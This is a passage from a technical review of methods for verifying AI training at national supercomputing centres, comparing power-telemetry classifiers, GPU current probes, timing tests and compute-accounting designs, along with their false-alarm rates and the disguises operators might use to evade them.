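In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) combined a year of power readings from Summit, a leading supercomputer at Oak Ridge, with the scheduler's logs. The jobs were unlabelled, so the researchers used a program to group about 200,000 of them by the shape of their power use. They kept 119 groups, containing about 60,000 jobs. The other 70 per cent fell into groups that were too small or too mixed to use.

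The researchers then trained a second program to assign jobs to these groups. It was right 86 per cent of the time with all 119 groups and 93 per cent with the first 17. Each group is a pattern of power use that many applications can share, so assigning a job to the right group does not identify its application. For example, most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs belonged to the same broad category of intensive, high-power computing.

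| Study | Measurement | What it recognised | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Current of one rack | 10 scientific benchmarks | Repeated runs, three-way split | F-score from 6% to 100% |
| Köhler and colleagues | Power of one server | 6 scientific benchmarks | Two of six runs held back | F1 of 98% and 85% |
| Tang and colleagues | One minute of GPU readings | 26 neural-network designs | 20% of data held back | Up to 93% accuracy |
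| Karimi and colleagues | Power of all Summit's nodes | 119 shapes of power use | 20% of jobs held back | 86% accuracy |

More recent work still sorts jobs by behaviour. *Minos* (2026) groups GPU programs by how often and by how much their power exceeds the chip's rated limit. Because the groups are meant for managing power, a program that trains a model can share a group with one that simulates a protein if both have the same power spikes.

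### From known programs to an unknown run

High accuracy in these studies depends on labels that a verifier might not have. Tang and colleagues knew what each job was because they had run it themselves, but their paper still gives two different counts, 172 and 241, for the jobs that trained one language model. On a production machine, the label normally comes from the user. Copos and Peisert point out that job logs often record only the program's name, which may be as uninformative as "a.out", the default name some tools give to any new program. A classifier trained on users' descriptions would also learn any mistakes in them.

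Most of the classifiers could also only assign labels from a fixed list, so they would label a new program as whichever known one it most resembled. Karimi and colleagues let their classifier label jobs "unknown", and it handled jobs from unfamiliar groups correctly 82 to 91 per cent of the time. Every few months, a person would have to review the unknown jobs, which would be plentiful on a research machine, and decide whether they formed a new group.

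Software changes also make an existing classifier less accurate. Karimi and colleagues trained their classifier on nine months of Summit's data. It assigned 92 per cent of the next month's known jobs to the right group, but only 49 per cent over the next three months. AI training changes quickly too. For instance, the switch to 8-bit numbers partway through the smaller Apertus run probably changed its power readings. A verifier would need to keep retraining the classifier and testing it on new jobs, and to check how recent any quoted accuracy was.

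None of these datasets contains a job on the scale of a frontier training run. The whole Supercloud cluster had 448 GPUs, about a ninth of the number used to train Apertus at full scale. The largest possible job on Perlmutter would use all 7,168 GPUs for 48 hours. At Apertus's 32 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 1.2×10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the European threshold. A run that reached the threshold would consist of more than 80 such jobs and occupy the entire machine for five and a half months. To identify the whole run, a verifier using a classifier that analyses each job separately would have to combine its results with the scheduler's records.

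Recognising a job as training also reveals little about what the model is for. Two models of the same design, one trained on novels and the other on chemistry papers, would require nearly the same calculations, and their power readings would probably look alike. Telemetry could show that a project claiming to simulate the climate was training a model instead. If a project openly trains language models, telemetry can help confirm the scale of the work, but evidence of its subject matter has to come from the data, the finished model or the people involved.

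### False alarms among ordinary jobs

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Copos and Peisert mention this base-rate problem as a weakness of many intrusion detection systems.

Suppose one large undeclared training run continued for 30 days of the month in which Perlmutter ran 75,703 jobs. With a limit of 48 hours per job, the run would need at least 15 jobs, leaving at most 75,688 ordinary ones. Suppose also, to begin with, that none of the ordinary jobs involved AI training.

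Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier, tested on jobs without any disguise, detected 98.9 per cent of training and raised a false alarm for 3.06 per cent of everything else. At those rates, the result for the month would be:

| | Jobs | Share flagged | Flagged jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 15 | 98.9% | 15 |
| Ordinary jobs | 75,688 | 3.06% | 2,316 |
| Total | 75,703 | | 2,331 |

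Only one alarm in 155 would be correct, and staff would have to look into about 75 false ones every day. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97 per cent of the same classifier's alarms were correct. The share is lower here because training makes up only one job in 5,000, whereas it made up more than half of their runs.

Many ordinary jobs at a national centre train small models. If a tenth of ordinary jobs did, the classifier would correctly flag about 7,500 training jobs that a verifier has no interest in, on top of nearly 2,100 false alarms. Only about one in 640 flagged jobs would then belong to the large run.

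A better classifier would help, but it would be hard to prove that it was good enough. Even to bring false alarms down to the same number as the 15 correct ones, it could wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 ordinary jobs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it met that standard, a tester would have to run it on about 15,000 ordinary jobs without a single false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's data include only 537 runs of inference and other non-training work.

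False alarms on real machines are a less severe problem than one would expect from the raw numbers, partly because they tend to repeat. Copos and Peisert cite earlier studies in which 10 to 50 applications made up 60 to 80 per cent of the work at many centres. If a popular simulation program sets off the alarm, it will probably do so every time, so staff could investigate it once and recognise it afterwards.

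Second, a verifier who cares only about large runs can use the accounts to rule out small projects before applying the classifier. Perlmutter could supply at most 5.3 million GPU-hours in that month, so at most 53 projects could have used 100,000 or more. A project that used less could have performed at most 1.1×10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the European threshold, even with its chips at full speed. If the same false-alarm rate held for whole projects, which nobody has tested, the classifier would wrongly flag one or two of the 53. It would also flag every project that had permission to train models, and an inspector would have to compare each of those with its proposal.

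## Controlled tests of detecting training from hardware signals

The users in these production studies had no reason to hide their work, and the researchers often did not know what a job was. In several experiments in 2026, the researchers ran every program themselves, so they knew what each one was, and in most of the experiments they sometimes tried to disguise training as something else. The results are a better guide to how a verifier would fare against a dishonest user, although all the experiments were small.

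Four of the studies used real hardware. Rahman and Tajdari read the counters built into GPUs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in a GPU's power cables with their own probe. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe to look for differences from recordings of permitted work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) sent puzzles to a GPU and timed the answers, a method meant for cases where a verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it.

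| Study | Hardware | Signal | Sample | Held back for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to 8 GPUs in one server | Nine counters, once a second | 1,404 runs, 117 GPU-hours | Runs, GPU models or disguises, in separate tests |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 | Current, 10 million readings a second | 1,610 recordings of 5 seconds | AI models or disguises, in separate tests |
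| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 | Current, 200,000 readings a second | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | A separate day |
| Monfared and colleagues | Nvidia T4 and H100 | Time taken to answer | 100 to 1,000 answers in most tests | Nothing, as they set no threshold for detection |

### Why training leaves a physical trace

Inference is much the same as the forward pass of training. Training adds the backward pass and then an update, which changes the parameters.

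The backward pass roughly triples the computation for each token. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this limits how well training can be disguised, because computation uses energy and a program that skipped the backward pass would no longer be training. This is true for a given number of tokens, but a power meter does not measure how many tokens a GPU processes, and a GPU that answers many questions can also draw a lot of power.

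They also examined a simpler method, comparing how much arithmetic a program does with how much data it moves to and from memory. On an H100, 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training fell within the range typical of training. A single average of this ratio is therefore not enough to identify training, and the classifiers in these studies mostly rely on how the readings change over time.

Gargiulo and Kulp say the update is the most recognisable phase. They expect memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, to limit the update, which would explain the brief dip in the GPU's current. During ordinary training, the dip recurs at every step.

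A dip is evidence that an update took place, but not that the model learned anything. Kimpson included training runs that discarded every update, and the monitor flagged them just as it flagged real training.

### Counters inside the GPU

The nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's study measure how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the computer. They recorded 867 training runs, 421 of which they had disguised, along with 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work. The average run lasted less than three minutes.

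Their classifier is a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It calculates 166 statistics from each 30-second stretch of readings. For the main test, they divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been tested. They kept all the readings from one run in the same group, so the classifier could not score well just by matching test readings to training readings from the same run.

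| What the classifier had not seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The individual run | 98.2% |
| The program, with no disguise | 97.6% on average |
| The model of GPU, with no disguise | At least 99.4% |
| The disguise (18 families designed without access to the classifier) | 95.2% on average, from 59% to 100% |
| The disguise (2 families designed with access to the classifier) | 43% and 87% |

The test behind the 98.2 per cent figure must have included disguised training, although the paper presents the figure as a baseline for undisguised work. The test covered 1,396 runs, and only 983 runs had no disguise. The false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent comes from the same test.

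The result for new GPU models is encouraging for a centre about to replace its machine, but it depends on training the classifier on data from a good mix of hardware. When the researchers trained it on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50 per cent.

They developed the 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each one. Once the classifier had trained on a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a verifier can train only on disguises it knows about. The more useful test leaves one family out of the training data, and five of the 20 families then scored below 90 per cent. The average for all 20 was 92.2 per cent. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote it as 98.2 per cent, which is the result of the main test.)

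In the last round, the researchers designed disguises after examining the existing classifier, which then missed up to 94 per cent of the disguised training. They compare this to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Keeping the classifier secret would not fully solve the problem, because it scored only 59 per cent on one family of disguises from the first round, which was designed without that access.

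With a detection rate of 43 per cent in each 30-second window, a verifier could still miss a training run that lasts months, because a disguise that works in one window will probably work in the next. If the misses were random, the verifier would soon discover the run.

Four of the 18 families in the table involve disguised training on several GPUs. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of this training, even when the disguise was held out, which is the most relevant result for large runs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result to the heavy traffic between GPUs during training. None of their nine counters measures the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier presumably detected the traffic through its effects on other readings.

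### Who reads the counter

These results depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of cheater: a customer who rents GPUs and controls only the programs that run on them, and an owner who controls all the software on the machine.

A user at a national centre is in the customer's position. The centre can read the counters with its own software, which an ordinary user cannot change, so a verifier who trusts the centre can apply these results fairly directly. If the verifier suspects the operator, Rahman and Tajdari say that the hardware must guarantee three things:

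1. The monitoring program reads the counters by a route that the operator cannot tamper with.
2. A key built into the hardware signs the readings, in a way that stops anyone from substituting another job's readings or replaying old ones.
3. The verifier can confirm that the monitoring program and its classifier are the approved versions.

The first guarantee is not available on today's GPUs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write that there are not yet any tamper-resistant routes for reading counters, or any monitoring firmware that can prove it is genuine. Monfared and colleagues point out that the H100 has no sealed log and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. They also doubt that the protected modes of current processors and GPUs would be enough, because researchers have repeatedly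 broken into them.

NVIDIA offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which uses cryptography to check the integrity of GPUs and so provides useful evidence about the hardware. But a program on the operator's own computer collects the telemetry and sends it to the service, so a verifier would still need proof that nobody had altered the readings on the way.

If the operator's software reads a counter, the verifier has to trust every step that produced the number. A verifier's own probe around the power cable requires much less trust because it measures the current directly. The operator can change that signal only by changing what the hardware does, which usually has drawbacks for the operator.

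An outside meter can also detect power use that the GPU's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power with a household meter while it ran 49 of their programs. For undisguised work, the two readings agreed well, with power at the wall rising by about 0.97 watts for each 1-watt rise in the GPU counter. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during undisguised AI work and simulation, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguises.

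The disadvantage of a probe is that somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site. A national centre could offer this more easily than a private company, but fitting a probe to every GPU would be a large undertaking anywhere.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the cables that supply extra power to one H200. They recorded 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 other conditions, mostly simple operations such as sorting or copying data. This gave 930 undisguised recordings, and they added 680 recordings of disguised training.

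The main test used recordings of models that were absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier sorted the undisguised recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the most common class. Accuracy was still 95 per cent with only one in every 256 readings, so a cheaper probe might do almost as well.

They tried four disguises. One was much harder to detect than the other three:

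| What the classifier had trained on | Three easier disguises | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Undisguised work and the other disguises | 99–100% | 48–88% |
| The same, plus a further rule | Not reported | 98–100% |
| All four disguises, tested on new models | 100% | 86–100% |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals that reflect differences between models. The last row shows that the classifier works well on a new model if it has been trained on the disguise. Unfamiliar disguises are harder to detect, as they were with the counters.

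The additional rule checks for the dip in current that an update produces. It changes the classifier's label from inference to training if the dip is brief, deep and dominated by low frequencies. This worked because the classifier averages over the whole recording and can miss a brief event.

Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so the 98 to 100 per cent is weaker evidence than the same result on an unknown disguise would be. They also chose the rule's threshold so that it would add no false alarms on their own undisguised recordings. When they chose the threshold from some recordings and checked it on others, the rule did add false alarms.

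All four disguises slowed training. For the four models with published figures, they cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent, and the hardest disguise cut it by 34 to 69 per cent. This would leave evidence in the centre's accounts, because a run that trains 28 per cent more slowly needs about 1.4 times as many GPU-hours, and one that trains 69 per cent more slowly needs more than three times as many. A run like the main one for Apertus would need 8 to 20 million GPU-hours instead of 6 million, and anyone disguising it would have to explain the larger project.

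A classifier built from one set of recordings may not work on another. Kimpson rebuilt two of these classifiers from the published data and tried them on new recordings from an H200. The one whose data included disguised workloads labelled all the declared prompt reading, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The one without them mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of it, but missed one disguised training run entirely. Some of this may be due to differences in equipment and method, since Kimpson's version reached 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings, against the published 97 per cent.

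### Comparing the signal with declared work

Kimpson addressed unknown disguises differently, with a monitor that needs no examples of training, disguised or otherwise. The verifier first records the GPU while it does the work the operator has declared. A program learns the usual pattern from these recordings and scores how unusual each later five-second stretch is. The monitor raises an alarm if three out of five consecutive stretches score above a threshold.

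In the declared work, one small language model with 168 million parameters processed prompts, generated text or sat idle. On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among the declared inference. Four episodes were excluded because they ran past the end of a recording. The monitor detected the other 188. When an episode set off a new alarm, it typically did so within about three seconds.

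In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the episode began, so only 141 set off a new one. The episodes included only one type of disguise. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of stretches with the other types, but those recordings came from the development stage, not the test day.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, and the false alarm came while it was idle. The monitor raised no false alarms during the 28 minutes of inference, but with so short a test, the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for a single GPU. A conventional classifier trained on the same GPU also found all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms during those 28 minutes.

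The weak point is the reference, the set of recordings that defines declared work. One part of it teaches the program what is normal, and a separate part sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that mistakes in the reference could cause two very different kinds of failure:

| Reference | Behaviour on the test day | Would the verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Detected all 188 episodes | Not applicable |
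| Only text generation, in both parts | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| Text generation in the first part, idling added to the second | Missed all 188 episodes, with no false alarms | No |

In the last case, the program rated idling as very unusual, so the threshold rose until idling no longer triggered an alarm. Hidden training then fell below the threshold too. The monitor can also miss hidden training if the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the operator is honest.

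Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and spread them over several days. With a reference recorded over a few minutes of one day, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. Verifiers should also run some known training from time to time to test the monitor. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the broken one in the last row of the table flagged 0.17 per cent. This check doesn't catch every fault, because with some damaged references the monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed hidden training.

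This method would suit a national centre less well than a company that serves a few models. An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Users of a research machine constantly write new programs, and nobody could record each one in advance. A centre might still use the method on nodes set aside for a fixed purpose, such as inference.

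### Puzzles for an untrusted machine

Monfared and colleagues assume the hardest case, in which the operator may have altered both the host computer and the GPU. Their verifier ignores the machine's own readings and sends the GPU a puzzle that takes a known time to solve on hardware of that type. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer comes back late.

The tests used three puzzles that make the GPU calculate. One is a search that many parts of the chip can share, another is a sequence of calculations that cannot be split up, and the third multiplies large blocks of numbers on the tensor cores. All three slowed down when a language model was running on the same GPU. The puzzles take power and speed away from legitimate work, so a verifier could not run them all the time without annoying the centre's users.

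The fourth test checks memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests an answer that depends on the data. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the host computer's memory. A very large language model pushed some of the data out, causing a detectable delay. The test hardly slows other programs, but they cannot use the memory it occupies.

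Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a study of detecting training, but the competing programs in the tests were all inference. The results show that a GPU is busy or that its memory is full, but not why. Monfared and colleagues also leave the rates of false alarms and missed cases for later work. At a national centre, the memory test would probably be most useful on GPUs that the operator says are idle, because any sign of activity would contradict the declaration.

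### From one server to thousands of chips

All these experiments were far smaller than a large training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and all their runs together took 117 GPU-hours. The main Apertus run used about 50,000 times as many GPU-hours. The experiments with current probes covered one GPU each. All four studies used only Nvidia hardware, whereas Frontier has AMD GPUs and Aurora has Intel ones.

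Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's study lasted long enough to include a complete update. At full scale, however, a step of the Apertus run took nearly six seconds, so a five-second recording could fall between two updates. Longer recordings would solve this, but the classifier would need retesting on runs with steps that long.

Scale could also make training easier to detect. In a large run, the GPUs calculate together and then exchange results, and they all wait for the slowest one. Their combined power draw therefore rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this cycle in a facility's total power draw, an approach that would require one meter instead of thousands of probes.

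The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated them. Their program divides five minutes of readings into 16-second frames, calculates the strength of each frequency in each frame, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only slowly. It allows for slow changes because the training cycle's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of simulated runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. Their program detected at least 96 per cent at every level of drift, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. It works only if the meter takes at least two readings a second.

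Only one of the eight simulated disguises defeated the program on five-minute observations, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of them in its strongest form. Over a whole day, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. The disguise did not slow the training down, but in small experiments the model needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality. The extra compute would appear in the accounts as extra GPU-hours, as with the slower training on the H200.

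A national centre would be harder to monitor this way than the simulated facility. The main run in the standard simulation accounted for 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power, whereas Apertus used at most 38 per cent of the GPUs on Alps. Work other than training can also set off the detector if it has a similar cycle, and many scientific simulations repeat the same calculation at each time step. The simulated runs completed a training step every 0.7 to 2 seconds. The verifier would need to search lower frequencies to find a run as slow as Apertus, which requires longer frames.

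Detecting training is also easier than measuring how much of it took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple relationship:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A power meter measures only total power, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the numbers being multiplied and the chip's voltage, so very different amounts of calculation can draw the same power. Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on Nvidia A100s and calculated how much undeclared work even a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. They expressed it as a share of the machine's maximum computation in the declared number format.

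The worst-case figure was 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 per cent because some formats are faster than the declared one. This is a cautious upper limit, but at least 41 per cent went undetected in an actual test. If the verifier could also impose strict conditions, such as rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

Even 5.9 per cent is a lot of computing on a large machine. The GH200 chips on Alps could perform at most 3.4×10^26 FLOP in a year. If the A100 result also held for them, that share would be about 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold.

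## Matching declared use to total use, and where the check can fail

A verifier who wants to rule out a prohibited run has to account for nearly everything a machine did. Compute accounting attempts this by matching the machine's declared uses to its total use. Baker and colleagues describe it in the most detail, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews. Their method, like most of the others below, is an untested design.

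### The subtraction

Compute accounting has five steps:

1. Count the chips and multiply by the hours in the period, to get the total chip-hours available.
2. Take off the hours when chips were idle or switched off, if there is evidence that they were.
3. Check that the declared jobs took place as described.
4. Work out how many chip-hours those jobs needed, and subtract them.
5. Ask whether the chip-hours left over could hold a prohibited run.

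Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an operator must ultimately argue that it has too few unverified chip-hours left to commit a violation.

Frontier's figures for 2024 show how much depends on the first two steps. Jobs used 72.5 million node-hours. If the machine had 9,408 nodes all year, it could have supplied 82.6 million, so about 12 per cent of its capacity went unused. Maintenance, faults and gaps between jobs presumably explain most of this. But the unused time comes to 81 million GPU-hours, enough for about 2.4×10^25 FLOP at ten times the double-precision peak and 32 per cent utilisation. A verifier would therefore need evidence, such as power readings, that the chips were idle. The chip count also matters. Oak Ridge's other published count, 9,856 nodes, would add 31 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about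 9×10^24 FLOP on the same assumptions.

Baker and colleagues suggest measuring chip-hours with an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. They expect this to be one of the easier parts, because a busy chip produces many physical effects that a sensor can detect.

The usual proposal for the third step is to re-run part of the work. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, retrains from the first and checks whether the result matches the second. To protect the developer's secrets, the re-run would take place on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have secured. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method was one to five years from being ready. An exact match is unlikely because GPUs can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences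 without accepting a forged record.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a cryptographic proof instead. The developer would commit to its data, model design and starting parameters before training, and a device on the network would independently record the traffic between servers. The developer could then prove that randomly chosen steps happened as stated, without revealing the model. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away and that the method would add roughly 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. The method would at first cover only the main training of dense models, and they list thirteen open problems.

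Either method could show that a declared run took place, but not directly how many chip-hours the whole run needed. That total depends on the machine, the code and the number of chips. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent.

### Three ways to account for the hours

Baker and colleagues offer three options for the fourth step, all based on sensors outside the chips. Option A assumes that the declared work ran efficiently:

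chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The verifier sets MFU at the highest realistic value for that kind of work. If the value is too low, the formula gives more hours than the work needed, and the operator could hide other work in the surplus. If it is too high, an honest operator with slow code cannot account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable MFU from similar jobs or from a model of the hardware, and helping honest operators speed up their code. A national centre runs programs by many research teams, so it could need a great deal of help.

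Option B counts operations instead of hours. The verifier estimates the total from the energy used and compares it with the declared work:

total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

operations accounted for = declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

Unlike MFU, hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes the calculations a program repeats to save memory. The strictest version of the check sets the ratio at 1, so all repeated calculations count as unexplained.

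Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5×10^25. If the operator attributes the difference to repeated calculations, the verifier has to decide whether to believe it. Repeating the whole forward pass adds only a third to the computation, so a 50% excess would need a further explanation. Baker and colleagues propose that the rules set a maximum ratio. A ban on repetition would be simpler to check but would make training much less efficient. The ban suits inference better, because inference doesn't normally repeat calculations.

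The weak point of Option B is that the energy needed for each operation varies widely, as the measurements on A100s showed. A power reading therefore gives only a rough total of operations.

Option C relies on each job's physical signature, such as its pattern of power use or data traffic over time:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected signature of a verified job

The verifier learns the signature by running the job on similar hardware or by modelling it. Scher and Thiergart propose a variant in which an inspector briefly sees the code, confirms what is running and records the signals, and afterwards monitors only the signals. They rate its feasibility as high but do not know how stable the signatures would be. The recordings must also be free of undeclared training, as Kimpson's tests showed.

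Another weakness of Option C, according to Baker and colleagues, is that a job might be made to use fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature. They call for research into whether this is possible. They also suggest using Options A and C together, since a change that made a program unexpectedly fast might also change its signature. Options A and B combine less well for training, because the strictest form of B penalises repetition, and the fastest training, which A assumes, often involves some repetition.

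### A small error on a large machine

This example of Option A uses invented round numbers. A centre supplies 100 million GPU-hours in a year, and each GPU has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. All the declared work is AI training, and the verifier knows exactly how many operations it required. The verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation.

| Centre | Actual utilisation | Declared FLOP | Hours accounted for | Hours apparently left over | Hours actually hidden |
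|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, as fast as assumed | 40% | 1.44×10^26 | 100 million | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, slower | 36% | 1.30×10^26 | 90 million | 10 million | 0 |
| Dishonest, faster | 44% | 1.44×10^26 | 100 million | 0 | 9.1 million |

The dishonest centre finished its declared work in 90.9 million hours, but under the formula all 100 million counted as declared work. The hidden hours could fit a training run of 1.4×10^25 FLOP. The slower honest centre appears to be missing enough hours for a run of about the same size. An error of just under 3 percentage points would be enough to hide a run at the European threshold.

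A more cautious assumption would replace this problem with another. If the verifier assumed 60 per cent utilisation, an honest centre running at 40 per cent could account for only 67 million of its 100 million hours.

The same percentage error matters much less on a small machine. With 1 million GPU-hours, the hidden run in the last row would be 1.4×10^23 FLOP, about a seventieth of the threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that measurement from outside the chips leaves significant error, and they recommend this kind of measurement where a relatively small undeclared share is tolerable.

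This check is much easier at a national centre with an honest operator, because the scheduler log already records how long each job held its chips and the verifier does not have to infer those hours for the whole machine. The verifier still has to establish that each job did only what its user declared. If a tenth of a 2-million-node-hour project on Frontier were left unexplained, those hours would yield about 5×10^23 FLOP on the same assumptions as before, a twentieth of the threshold. Accounting by project could therefore work with percentage errors that would be far too large for the machine as a whole.

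When the remainder is too big to dismiss, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the facility or project concerned, and then use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand a temporary shutdown. At a science centre, that would also stop every other project on the machine.

### Checking simulations

Most jobs at a science centre are simulations, and the options above suit them poorly. Simulations have no simple, general formula for the number of operations, as language models do, so the verifier would have to count the operations of each program, for example by running part of it with a profiler.

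Utilisation is also harder to estimate. Many simulations spend most of their time waiting for memory and use only a small part of the chip's arithmetic capacity. If a program runs at 2 per cent utilisation and the verifier assumes 3 per cent, the formula accounts for only two-thirds of the hours the program used.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with non-AI work in AI data centres. They were not writing about science centres, where some would work better than others:

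| Suggestion | Suitability for a science centre |
|---|---|
| Move the work to chips not specialised for AI | Poor on a machine like Frontier, whose computing power is mostly in GPUs |
| Do the task with a neural network and verify it as AI work | Possible for some tasks, but it changes the scientific method |
| Re-run samples of the work | Good for programs that save their progress |
| Classify the work as non-AI from its code or data traffic | Useful, but new programs would need regular review |
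| Examine non-sensitive work openly | Good for open research |

A verifier can re-run part of a simulation much as it would part of a training run, by picking two neighbouring saved states and repeating the calculation between them. If a program analyses many separate items, such as possible drugs, the verifier repeats the analysis for a random sample. Short segments would be best for climate models, because tiny rounding differences grow over time. Some extra tests for forged training records do not work for simulations. For example, a verifier can check whether an AI model improved with more compute at roughly the usual rate, but simulations follow no such trend.

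A verifier might need only a modest number of checks, because a large run takes up so much of the machine. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use more than 9 per cent of a year's GPU-hours on Alps. If a verifier chose 30 of that year's GPU-hours at random and examined the job behind each one, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from the run. This assumes that the list of jobs is complete and that examining a job always exposes a false description.

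Re-running a simulation can confirm that it produced the declared result, but the simulation may still have needed less computing than its user claimed. Baker and colleagues call this inflated compute use. To detect it, they would look for duplicate declarations, require intermediate results that others can reproduce, and examine code for calculations with no purpose. They expect examining the code to be the most difficult.

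Science centres' clearest advantage over companies is their openness. For open research, such as Oak Ridge's category 1 projects, an inspector could probably read the code and data directly, without a trusted cluster. Only proprietary or sensitive work would then require the harder methods.

Baker and colleagues also propose checking whether the declared work makes sense for the organisation. They would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. The same claim from a national laboratory might be ordinary, so this check is much weaker at a science centre.

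### How the main designs differ

Many of these ideas come from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves the part of a model's parameters held in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. The developer keeps a training transcript, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, and the developer must show that a genuine transcript leads to each recorded hash. The inspectors use a directory of chip owners to find out which chips exist.

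With this approach, one snapshot from a prohibited run would be enough to expose it, so the verifier doesn't need to explain every chip-hour. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run at least twice the size of the threshold, which in this case is about 10^25 FLOP. By the same formula, a machine with as many GPUs as Alps would need only about 80 inspections a year. Both figures assume that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and that inspectors can detect any tampering.

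The design has a serious limitation for science centres. Shavit names climate modelling as work that a chip cannot readily distinguish from training, and would exempt some chips from logging until better methods exist. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the operator agreed to have monitored, and at a science centre most of the machine could easily be exempt.

Scher and Thiergart rely on a registry of how each chip was used, which the verifier checks by re-running jobs, measuring signals or reading code. They point out that more access can make up for immature technology. For example, an inspector who can read the code needs no new hardware, though the operator may not want to share the code.

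They also propose limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips, with, for example, 128 chips in each group. A group could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, so the verifier would not need to know exactly what the group was computing. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. But many projects win time on the largest machines because their simulations need thousands of closely connected chips, and the limits would make those simulations impractical.

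| Design | Main evidence | Treatment of simulations | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Snapshots from randomly inspected chips | Exempts some chips | Secure logging on chips and reliable tests of transcripts |
| Scher and Thiergart | A registry of chip use, checked in several ways | Uses many of the same checks as for AI work | Trusted data centres, or much more access for inspectors |
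| Baker and colleagues | Outside measurements matched to verified declarations | Offers a separate set of checks | Sensors, models of each workload and trusted clusters |

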